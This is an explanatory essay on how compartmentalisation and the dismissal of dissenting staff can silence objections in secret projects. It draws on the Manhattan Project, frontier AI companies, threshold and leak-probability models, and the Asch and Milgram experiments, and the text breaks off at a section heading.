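# Compartmentalisation and the removal of dissenting staff in secret technology projects

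## What the two practices are, and what would show that they silence objections

Compartmentalisation means giving each person on a project only the information that managers judge necessary for their task. Armies, intelligence services and some technology companies use it, and they enforce it by dismissing people who mishandle secrets or withdrawing their access. Both practices protect real secrets, but they can also prevent staff from forming objections to the project, or prevent those objections from reaching anyone able to act on them. It is hard to establish how often this happens and whether the people in charge intend it.

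### What the practices are for

One argument for compartmentalisation is that the fewer people know a secret, the fewer can betray or lose it. If each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others, the chance that it gets out is about 10 per cent for a group of ten and more than 99 per cent for a group of 500. Real people are not equally careless and do not act independently, but the risk still rises with the number who know. The Congressional Research Service, in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, describes the aim of the American rules in similar terms, as lowering the probability that outsiders obtain government information and use it to harm the country.

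Leaks and espionage are a real danger to secret projects. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). According to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage. They learned of the most successful Soviet spying, at the bomb laboratory itself, only after the war.

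A security clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level, but it does not entitle the holder to see all of them. Need-to-know is the further rule that access depends on the person's current task, not on rank or trustworthiness alone. Under President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for a lawful and authorised government function. An earlier presidential order, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), leaves the need-to-know decision to someone who already holds the information. A physicist who wonders whether a reactor is safe therefore has to persuade a colleague that he needs the answer for his job, which usually does not include assessing the reactor's safety.

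The Manhattan Project applied compartmentalisation particularly strictly. Workers were allowed only the information their own jobs required and, where possible, belonged to small teams that could not inspect or discuss the work of others. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient.

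Officials who break these rules by disclosing secrets, even through negligence, face sanctions under Executive Order 13526 ranging from a reprimand to loss of access and removal from their post. Loss of access alone can end a career in secret work. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and it requires agencies to protect people who challenge a classification from retribution. That protection covers disputes over whether a document should be secret, but not disputes over whether the project is wise. An American statute, which ProPublica reproduces, also gives people who lose their access a right to hear the reasons and reply, unless the head of the agency decides that national security rules this out.

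### Objecting, consulting, whistleblowing and leaking

An objection is a stated disagreement with a project's aims, safety or conduct, made inside or outside the project. An internal objection goes to a colleague, a manager or a board. Under strict compartmentalisation, even an internal objection can break a rule if it goes to a colleague in another compartment.

Staff also speak to outsiders with their employer's permission, such as contractors, academic reviewers or third-party assessors (outside organisations given access to a company's systems or records to judge their safety). In some industries the law gives staff a way to raise concerns outside the company that their employer cannot block. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1996), which licenses American reactors, expects employers to let workers bring safety concerns to the Commission as well as to management. It also expects that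 workers will normally have told their employer first or at the same time, which some commenters feared would discourage reports.

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone thought able to correct it. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, a survey chapter, gives a similarly broad definition from the scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, along with a narrower one that covers only releasing non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. The broad definition is more useful for studying silence, since many people go to their own managers first. A leak is the disclosure of confidential information to someone not authorised to receive it, whatever the motive. An engineer who reports a danger to her company's safety office is blowing the whistle but not leaking. Sending a journalist a picture of an unreleased product for fun is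 only a leak.

An invented case shows how one act can fit two of these descriptions. An engineer writes a six-page note arguing that her company cut short the testing of a new system. She includes two unpublished test scores and emails the note to a university professor who has advised the company before. She says this is authorised contact because her team often asks the professor for comments and her manager has encouraged staff to seek outside views. The company calls it a leak because the professor's confidentiality agreement covered a different system and company policy forbids sharing unpublished scores. Both sides could be honest, and an outsider would need to see the agreement, the policy and whatever her colleagues had sent the professor in earlier months to judge between them. If she had sent the same pages to a regulator with power to halt the release, she could have called it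 whistleblowing, and the company might still have called it a leak.

### The four steps of an objection

An effective objection normally takes four steps. Someone learns a fact, sees what it means, finds others who share the worry, and reaches a person who can act. A determined person can object without allies, but managers find a lone objector easier to ignore.

Compartmentalisation could stop an objection at any of these steps. It can keep people from learning a fact at all. At one Manhattan Project plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. It can also leave people with facts they cannot interpret. The physicist Leo Szilard complained after the war that nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". He was talking about delay in building the bomb,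 not about dissent, but the same separation could hide a danger. Compartmentalisation can also make allies hard to find. The Nuclear Museum notes that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Finally, the people with power to intervene may lack access themselves. Groves applied his rule to members of Congress, most of whom knew nothing of the project while it spent public money.

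Dismissal usually comes later, after the critic has learned the fact and understood what it means. She loses contact with colleagues who might have agreed with her, her standing with managers, and access to further facts. Dismissal also affects the people who stay. A chilling effect is silence among people who have seen, or expect, the punishment of someone who spoke up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes this effect to what fellow workers perceive, so a fully justified dismissal can have the same effect as an unjust one. It suggests that managers explain to other staff, as far as privacy and law allow, why the action was not retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern. A secret project may be unable to give that explanation, since the details of the breach are often secret too.

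Dismissal can also backfire, because someone with no job left to protect may go to the press. Some employers guard against this with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids an employee to criticise the employer, often even after leaving.

All of this can happen without anyone wanting silence. *Secrecy at Work*, a book on secrecy in organisations, starts from the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that secrecy is intentional concealment. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" instead describes the ignorance that an organisation's division of work produces unintentionally. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, applies her term to the poor communication within NASA's layers of administration that compounded the problems behind the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The engineers at Thiokol who worked on Challenger's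 booster rockets did raise concerns, but the relevant information never came together in one place, according to a summary of Vaughan's account by Psych Safety, a website on speaking up at work.

Compartmentalisation falls between Bok's idea and Vaughan's. The concealment is deliberate, but it may be aimed at foreign spies, and a worried engineer's ignorance may be a by-product. Showing that silencing was intended requires evidence of purpose, such as an order that gives the objection as its reason. Showing that it was a side effect requires evidence that the rules blocked an objection and were made for an unrelated reason. Sometimes staff knew enough to object, were heard and lost the argument, which is not silencing even if the decision turned out badly.

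### Why an employer might dismiss a critic for a leak

When an employer dismisses a critic and gives a leak as the reason, there are at least five possible explanations. The critic may have committed a breach so serious that the employer would have dismissed anyone for it. The leak may be a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one, even if the leak did happen. It may be a case of selective enforcement, in which the employer punishes a critic for a real breach but tolerates the same breach by others. The employer may have had a mixed motive, acting partly because of the breach and partly because of the criticism. Or the employer may have made a mistake, such as blaming the wrong person, misreading the document, or treating something as confidential that was not.

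Selective enforcement is often the best evidence of a pretext, but it can also arise without one, for instance when a manager reads a critic's emails more closely than anyone else's and so finds more breaches. When the motive is mixed, the useful question is whether the employer would have dismissed the same person for the same breach if she had never objected to anything. The most helpful evidence is records of how the employer treated comparable breaches and documents written before the dispute began. It counts against an employer if its stated reason changes over time.

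Proof that the breach took place is weaker evidence of why someone was removed than employers tend to suppose. The Manhattan Project's security officers found hundreds of careless disclosures, and where breaches are that common, anyone looking for grounds to remove a particular person has a fair chance of finding them. Those in charge also had discretion in applying the rules. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory, despite a security officer's doubts, because he judged Oppenheimer essential. Leniency towards a useful man doesn't show that they used the same discretion to punish critics.

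The critics' case also has a weakness. People who believe a project is dangerous have more reason than their colleagues to disclose its secrets. Critics might therefore be overrepresented among dismissed staff even if the employer enforced its rules evenly.

### The two bodies of cases

The Manhattan Project, which Groves directed for the Army, ran from 1942 to 1946 and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, set up in early 1942, designed the reactors and worked out plutonium chemistry. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which Oppenheimer led from 1943, designed the bombs. A June 1943 agreement limited what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. It excluded weapons and time schedules, among other subjects, so a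 Chicago scientist with doubts about the bomb might not know how long he had to voice them. Compartmentalisation was incomplete. Oppenheimer sought a middle way between open exchange and Groves's rule in a memo that the historian Alex Wellerstein has published in *Documents from Restricted Data*. In a historical case study of the project, Borpujari (2021) finds a grey area of "open secrecy" in which some staff were partly inside the circle of people who knew.

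The present-day cases come from the companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their secrets include training methods, unreleased test results and model weights (the numbers that store what a system has learned). Like the wartime physicists, some of their staff think the technology could do grave harm. Outsiders know the companies' internal rules mainly from company publications, press reports and former staff.

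Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that private firms play a large part in developing it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Most of this literature concerns treaties, deterrence and regulation, where those objections are strongest. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, make a claim that bears directly on staff. They argue from the early nuclear years that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation.

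Two other differences matter more for the treatment of dissent, and the first is authority. The wartime Army could draft a man whom a laboratory had discharged and post him where officers could watch him, and it could censor the mail at Los Alamos. An AI company can dismiss staff, sue them or offer them money for silence, but it cannot conscript them, and they can usually find work with a rival.

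Governments and companies also keep different kinds of secret. Officials classify a document because they judge that its disclosure would damage national security, whereas a firm keeps a trade secret because it gives the firm an advantage over competitors. Executive Order 13526 expressly forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, which is an ordinary motive for secrecy in a company. State classification of AI research was still only a proposal when Mark and Scher (2025) examined it in *Governing AI R&D*. They think that the Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent, but that American courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also point out that physicists, including Szilard, withheld results voluntarily before the state required it. Szilard's early advocacy of secrecy was consistent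 with his later position as one of the fiercest critics of compartmentalisation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that silence follows from certain assumptions about who knows what and who fears whom, but not that those assumptions hold in any real project. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because the experimenter assigns people to conditions at random, but the subjects are mostly strangers with little at stake, and none of them risks their career by speaking up.

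The declassified archive preserves the reasons officials gave each other at the time, which are the best evidence of intent. Security officers wrote much of it, recording what they were looking for. Company documents show the rules but not how managers apply them. Case reports from AI companies are detailed, but most of the detail comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Even the record of a departure can mislead. *Concerted ignorance*, a study of cover-up in organisations, describes firings that pass as resignations and the reverse. Surveys can estimate how often people suffer for reporting a problem, but they miss everyone who never learned of one. A court or tribunal can test an employer's stated reason against documents and witnesses, though a settled case may leave no finding.

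Silence leaves few records, since a conversation that never took place cannot be documented. Rappert (2010) observes in *Making Silence Matter* that researchers find it especially hard to give an account of their subject when secrecy limits their access. The cases that become known are mostly those in which silencing failed. Suppose that employers try to suppress 100 objections and succeed with 90, while the other ten become public. An outsider would find ten failed attempts, just as if there had been only ten attempts and all had failed. Counting known cases therefore cannot show how often silencing succeeds. It helps more to look for suppressed objections that left a trace in drafts, diaries, undelivered letters or interviews given after the secrecy had lifted, and to compare sites with stricter and looser rules, though such sites usually differ in other ways too.

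## Theory: how an objection can be stopped

An organisation can stop objections even if nobody in it intends to. Several theories from sociology and economics explain how, and some also cover employers who do want silence. They help to identify which of the four steps fails in a given case and what evidence would show why.

### Ignorance that nobody planned

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The contractor's engineers had objected to the launch in a teleconference the evening before, but NASA's managers went ahead. One of the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, failed to seal in the cold. Hot gas burned through the joint and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew.

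O-rings had been eroding on earlier flights too. Each time the damage was worse than the design allowed but the shuttle still came home, engineers and managers reinterpreted the damage as understood and tolerable, and the formal review before each flight confirmed their view. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, as Psych Safety explains. Structural secrecy made it harder to correct, since nobody had all the evidence in one place. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers' objection reached managers who could act on it, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade them.

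The same facts can look like a cover-up, because the official investigation found that NASA managers had kept the teleconference dispute from their superiors, against the agency's reporting rules. Vaughan nevertheless concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake and involved no misconduct, according to the University of Chicago Press description of *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Her reading implies that, in other cases too, a warning missing from senior managers' files is weak evidence of concealment. To establish concealment, one also has to know what the people below them thought worth passing on.

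NASA's divisions were mostly a by-product of its size, although PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice of the book on a US government patient-safety website, also mentions a tendency towards secrecy within the separate groups. A compartmentalised project adds a rule that staff withhold information by default. A manager there who fails to pass on a warning may not have meant to suppress it, because he may have seen no need for his superiors to know. The rule also gives an excuse to a manager who did mean to suppress it.

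### Who leaves and who stays

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most forcefully. In one of his examples, the parents who mind most about a failing state school move their children to private schools, and the state school loses the parents most likely to make it improve. Similarly, if only four engineers in a team of 20 are willing to argue with management and all four resign, the team loses a fifth of its staff and has nobody left who will object.

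Dismissal removes the same kind of person, but the employer chooses who goes. Hirschman noted that people in power sometimes welcome exit for this reason, as when Latin American rulers encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A generous payment to a departing critic could serve the same purpose. A critic who stays may still be ignored. Hirschman described American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where colleagues came to treat their dissent as a predictable ritual.

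The effect of being able to leave easily is less clear. Someone who can quickly find a job with a rival has less reason to stay and argue, but her threat to resign is also more credible. Hirschman recognised both effects, and which is stronger depends on how much the employer minds losing her. Secrecy weakens the threat in one respect, because someone who resigns over a classified danger may be unable to tell her colleagues why. They would then lose a dissenter without learning what she objected to.

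### Waiting for others to speak

The loss of one person can matter far more than her share of the staff suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) examined situations in which people's willingness to act depends on how many others have already acted. His main example was a riot, but he also had strikes in mind, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

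Suppose a project has 100 staff who all worry about the same danger. One of them will object whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another will object once one colleague has done so, a third once two have, and so on up to a person who waits for all 99 others. The first objection prompts the person with threshold 1 to object, those two objections prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have objected.

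If the person with threshold 1 is removed, the first objector still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so she remains alone. Granovetter replaced this person with someone whose threshold was 2, which has the same result. He remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching "a demented troublemaker", although the two crowds are almost identical. A manager could make the same mistake by concluding from a single complaint that the worry was eccentric, when all 99 of his staff shared it.

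The person whose absence caused the silence had not yet said anything. The outcome would be the same whether she was dismissed or moved away to be near her parents. An employer would also find it hard to cause this silence deliberately, because nobody can see a colleague's threshold. Someone who has already objected is much easier to identify. If the employer removes that person before anyone else hears of the objection, nobody is left who is willing to go first.

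Compartmentalisation can produce a similar silence without anyone being removed. If the same 100 people are split, in order of threshold, into ten closed rooms of ten, nobody learns what happens in another room. In the first room the thresholds run from 0 to 9, and all ten people object. In the second room even the boldest person will object only after ten others have, so nobody starts. The same is true of the other eight rooms, and only ten of the 100 people object.

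Filling the rooms in order of threshold is a generous assumption, since it puts the people most willing to speak in the same room. If managers assign people to rooms at random, the person with threshold 1 has a 9 in 99 chance of sharing a room with the person with threshold 0, so about 91 per cent of the time there is only one objector. Random assignment would hinder the spread of objection less if people responded to the share of their own room that had objected, because one objector is a tenth of a room of ten. Even so, the objection could not spread beyond that room.

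These examples depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. If there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, an employer can remove both people with threshold 1 and all 98 who remain will still object. Granovetter found that the arrangement in which everyone acts is easy to upset. When he simulated groups in which people gave extra weight to their friends' behaviour, the most common result under most settings was that only one person acted. He also considered groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population with the same even spread of thresholds. About 37 per cent of these groups would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent would have one starter and nobody willing to follow.

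A small difference in thresholds can also greatly increase the number of people who act. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the number who act jumps from about six to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. Two laboratories with the same rules and very similar staff could therefore show widely different amounts of dissent. This makes it hard to attribute a difference in dissent between a strict site and a relaxed one to their rules.

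Granovetter assumed that people can see how many others have acted. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran was more concerned with how many others would like to act, which people cannot see. He used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to express a preference in public that differs from their private one. Each person who pretends to be content makes agreement look more widespread, which discourages others from objecting. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the governments' opponents.

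In a secret project, a colleague may also be silent because someone in another compartment has already dealt with the danger. A worried engineer who believes this may stop worrying and not object, because she has misjudged the situation rather than because she is afraid. Kuran's theory must be used carefully as evidence, since a critic could use it to count every contented employee as a secret dissenter. Private letters and diaries from the time can help to distinguish contented employees from secret dissenters, and experimenters can compare what people say in private with what they say in front of others.

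### How many people can keep a secret

Someone who cannot get an objection heard inside a project may take it outside. In the simplest model of leaks, each of N insiders has the same probability p of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The probability that nobody leaks for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). With p = 0.001 and a period of five years, this is about 99 per cent for 1,000 insiders and 22 per cent for 50.

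The formula applies equally to spies, careless clerks and whistleblowers. An employer who cuts the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 purely to keep out spies also makes it much less likely that a whistleblower will know enough to speak out.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a model of this kind to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. Grimes calculated the chance that at least one insider leaks in a year and treated it as a constant yearly rate, which gives about 96 per cent and 22 per cent in the example above. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the PRISM surveillance programme of the American National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret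 had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. To keep his estimates of p low, he also counted insiders generously, including the agency's entire staff of 30,000 in the PRISM case.

His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year, and his highest was about 60 times that. The simple formula gives very different answers across this range.

| Yearly chance that one insider leaks | At least one leak in 5 years, 1,000 insiders | At least one leak in 5 years, 50 insiders |
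|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 (lowest estimate by Grimes) | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.000245 (highest estimate by Grimes) | 71% | 6% |
| 0.001 (the example above) | 99% | 22% |

Grimes concluded that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. This supports the case for compartmentalisation as a security measure, but the paper drew strong criticism. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had applied a formula for a constant rate to cases in which the number of insiders falls over time. His graphs therefore showed a secret becoming less likely to have already come out as the years passed, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over time. His results for a constant number of insiders did not change. Another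 reader in the same exchange objected that three cases could not give a general value of p when the value for one was more than 50 times the values for the others.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes a more fundamental criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that a sample of only exposed secrets cannot show how quickly secrets in general come out, because nobody knows how many are still hidden. He also objects to counting whole institutions as insiders, because the number of people in a position to discover a secret has little to do with how many the institution employs. Grimes had anticipated the first objection and thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. That reply is hard to assess without some idea of how many secrets have survived.

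Hagen also reports that another philosopher, M Dentith, observed that no participant exposed any of the three secrets. Frederic Whitehurst exposed forensic fraud at the FBI in which he had taken no part, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. A strict need-to-know rule would exclude people like them, who work near a secret without being party to it. Compartmentalisation also limits what any one leak can reveal. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, who was a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, as a witness to plans being divided up for this purpose.

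A further weakness is that the model treats leaks as independent events. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrected the model but kept this assumption. Insiders often have the same reasons to talk or to keep quiet. Suppose that nine projects in ten give nobody a reason to leak, while in the tenth each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking every year. The average annual chance per insider is still 0.001, as in the first example. Yet the chance of a leak within five years is now about 10 per cent with 1,000 insiders, instead of 99 per cent, and about 9 per cent with 50. Cutting the number of insiders makes almost no difference in this example, because the risk depends mainly on whether the project has alarmed its staff.

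### What a real breach can reveal about motive

A different problem of probability concerns what an outsider can infer from a dismissal for leaking. In a hypothetical company of 100 staff, ten are known critics of its main project. Six of the critics (60 per cent) have broken a disclosure rule at some time, as have 27 of the other 90 staff (30 per cent).

An honest employer who checks everyone and dismisses every offender would dismiss six critics and 27 others. Critics would then lose their jobs at twice the rate of other staff, even though the employer had no intention of silencing them. An employer who wanted to get rid of the critics could dismiss the same six and spare the 27. In both cases the six critics really did break the rule and the employer can prove it, so his motive can be established only from how he treated the other 27 offenders.

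However, fair enforcement can weaken dissent as much as unfair enforcement does. The honest employer has also lost six of his ten critics. If a new danger appears next year, he has only four people left who are likely to object to it, as many as the employer who set out to silence his critics.

Even knowing how an employer treats known offenders may not be enough. Suppose a third employer searches the email of all ten critics but only nine other staff, and dismisses every offender he finds. He finds six critics and about three others, so critics lose their jobs at nearly 20 times the rate of everyone else. He can truthfully say that he punished every breach he discovered. An outsider would also need to know whose email he searched and why. He may have had a good reason for choosing those people, for example if the search began with a leaked document that mainly critics had handled.

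Publicity makes the inference harder. Only six of the 33 people the honest employer dismissed were critics, but a journalist is much more likely to write about a dismissed critic than about someone who was careless with a slide. If newspapers report only the six, their readers cannot distinguish this company from the selective one. The comparison with other staff must also be fair. An employer may reply that the 27 made indiscreet remarks at lunch while the critics sent out documents, and he may be right. Courts that test an employer's motive face the same difficulty, but they can at least order him to produce his records.

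### Protecting informants with noise

If an inspector visits a team only after someone has complained, the manager can infer from the visit that someone complained, and in a small team he may be able to guess who. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a manager threatens to punish the likely informant if an inspection takes place. When inspections follow only from reports, he never has to carry out the threat, because his frightened staff say nothing and no inspector comes.

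Their remedy is to make the inspector's response to reports partly random, so that she sometimes inspects when nobody has reported anything and sometimes does nothing after a report. Suppose there are 100 teams and someone has reported a problem in ten of them. The inspector visits 60 per cent of those ten, which is six teams, and 20 per cent of the other 90, which is 18. A manager who sees her arrive and assumes that someone informed on him has only a one in four chance of being right.

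The noise also means that a manager who carries out his threat must punish people after inspections that nobody prompted, and he may lose good staff by doing so. His staff will notice that keeping quiet no longer protects them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend getting people to report first, and then increasing enforcement without making an inspection a stronger sign that someone has reported. In the example, the inspector could raise her rates to 90 and 30 per cent, and the manager's chance of being right would still be one in four.

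Under this method, the inspector ignores four of the ten reports at the lower rates, which may be unacceptable if one of them concerns a reactor about to overheat. She also makes three-quarters of her visits to teams where nobody complained. Compartmentalisation makes her sources easier to identify. If only two people knew about a failed test and she asks about it, a record of random visits will not hide her source. She would have to ask every team the same wide range of questions, and she would need access to the answers. A third-party assessor with a right to make unannounced visits could do this in principle, but not if the company chooses what the assessor sees.

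### How restriction can provoke leaks

Restriction and dismissal can increase the chance that someone speaks as well as reduce it. Grimes thought that if the organisers of a conspiracy removed members rapidly, panic and disunity would spread among those who remained. He modelled this by making each remaining person's chance of leaking inversely proportional to the number of insiders. When these chances are small, the rise in each person's chance of leaking almost exactly cancels out the fall in numbers. An employer who halves the number of insiders, and thereby makes each of the others twice as likely to leak, gains no security.

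The threshold example is even more sensitive. After the person with threshold 1 is dismissed, the other 99 have thresholds of 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and only the person with threshold 0 objects. If the dismissal angers the others slightly, so that each will speak with one fewer companion, their thresholds run from 0 to 98 without a gap and all 99 object. If it frightens them, so that each wants one more companion, nobody objects.

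Dismissal may make a person more likely to speak out. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, a philosophical paper, discusses Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which holds that insiders are more likely to reveal a secret when they have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. A dismissed employee has less to lose by speaking, unless she is bound by a non-disparagement agreement.

Blocking objections inside an organisation can also push them outside. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI before the affair became public, and Buxtun went to the press after managers at the Public Health Service did not take his concerns seriously. Both men understood the facts and had tried to persuade people who could act. Had their managers listened, they would have had less reason to go further. However, these two are known because they persisted, and nobody can count the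 employees who gave up after objecting once.

A leak may also achieve nothing. The Tuskegee researchers had published their findings in medical journals for years before Buxtun's disclosure, and Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to other conspiracies that most people ignored. For restriction to backfire, someone outside has to believe the leak and have the power to respond. Inside the project, colleagues have to hear about the dismissal and doubt the reason given for it. Compartmentalisation makes both less likely, since people in the next room may not know that the dissenter has gone or what she said.

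## Laboratory experiments on dissent, divided tasks and punishment for reporting

An experimenter, unlike a historian, can remove a dissenter from a group and observe how the others respond. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this in the 1950s, although he was studying conformity rather than dismissal. Later experimenters divided a harmful task among several people, divided the facts needed for a decision, or let people punish those who had reported misconduct.

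### Losing an ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat with six to eight people who were working for Asch. Everyone was asked to say in turn which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and the student had to agree with them or contradict them aloud. The 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time in those rounds, compared with an error rate of less than 1 per cent without such pressure. About a quarter of the students never gave in. The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, points out that most answers (63.2 per cent) went against the majority, so the results arguably show people's independence too.

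Some of the students who gave in decided that they must be wrong. Many others suspected that the majority was mistaken but went along anyway, which is the gap between private and public opinion that Kuran described. The majority did nothing to threaten them. Asch explained in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) that he had told its members not to argue with the student, look directly at him or feign surprise.

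Students made errors 3.6 per cent of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6 per cent when two did and 31.8 per cent when three did. Adding more opponents made little difference. If the same is true at work, a lone doubter in a closed team of four faces nearly as much pressure as they would in a whole department.

Students made only a quarter as many errors when one ally always answered correctly. Their errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when a dissenter chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice. An employer who removes a critic whose objections are mistaken may therefore make it harder for her colleagues to raise sound ones.

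In another version, Asch had the ally answer correctly for six rounds and then join the majority. While the ally supported them, 18 of the 27 students were completely independent, but after he changed sides they gave in about as often as students who had never had an ally. Asch suspected that they were reacting to the desertion as well as to being alone, so he also ran a version in which the ally left the room, having said beforehand that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after he left, but less sharply than after a desertion.

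The ally's departure is the closest laboratory parallel to the removal of a dissenter. The students became more compliant even though nobody had punished him. The comparison with desertion suggests that a critic who stays and publicly changes her mind discourages dissent among her colleagues more than one who leaves. But the ally left for an innocent reason, an appointment with the dean. Asch did not test the effect of someone in charge expelling him for breaking a rule. Such an expulsion might frighten the others or make them angry.

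Asch's participants were white male students aged 17 to 25. In 2023, Franzen and Mader repeated his basic experiment with 210 people, randomly assigned to two groups. FORRT's *Conformity*, a guide to classic studies and their replications, reports that they paid one group a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 33 per cent without this payment and 25 per cent with it, so a small reward for accuracy reduced conformity but did not end it. Franzen and Mader did not repeat the versions in which the ally deserts or leaves.

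### Dividing a harmful task

At Yale in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience to orders that seemed to cause serious harm, whereas a wrong answer in Asch's experiments hurt nobody. He told each volunteer that he would be the "teacher" in a memory study. The teacher had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time from 15 up to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he protested and demanded that the experiment stop. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) reported that 26 of 40 men in his baseline version continued to 450 volts.

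In another version, the participant only read out the memory test while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that these participants excused themselves by saying the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. He thought the division of labour had a similar effect across modern society, because nobody has to face the consequences of the whole act.

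The participants in Milgram's experiment knew what was happening, so ignorance cannot explain why they continued. The experiment suggests that dividing work can weaken objections even when nobody hides anything. Compartmentalisation also keeps workers from knowing what they are part of, and Milgram's result cannot show how much difference that makes.

The comparison with the baseline may also exaggerate the effect of the smaller role, because these participants saw another apparent volunteer willing to give the shocks. When Milgram seated participants between two obedient peers but left them in charge of the switch, 29 of 40 went to 450 volts. The rise from 29 to 37 is probably a fairer measure of that effect than the rise from the baseline of 26.

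In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined data from 21 of the 23 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment and checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. They used a baseline in which 25 of 40 participants obeyed, which barely changes the comparisons.

| Version of Milgram's experiment | Continued to 450 volts, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Participant gives the shocks (Milgram's 1965 baseline) | 26 |
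| Same, with two obedient peers | 29 |
| Participant reads the test, another person gives the shocks | 37 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 |
| Two peers refuse to continue | 4 |

Fewer participants obeyed fully when the learner was closer to them. Sixteen did so when he sat in the same room, and only 12 when they had to hold his hand to the plate. When he was next door, however, hearing him cry out made almost no difference, as 25 obeyed fully when they could hear him and 26 when they could not. Staff might similarly learn more about the harm their project could do and still not object.

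In Milgram's experiments, participants were much less obedient when the experimenter left the room, but more obedient when they were farther from the person they believed they were shocking. Compartmentalisation can separate workers both from the people who direct their work and from its consequences. Because these two kinds of distance had opposite effects, the results cannot be used to predict what would happen when a project combines them.

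### When others refuse

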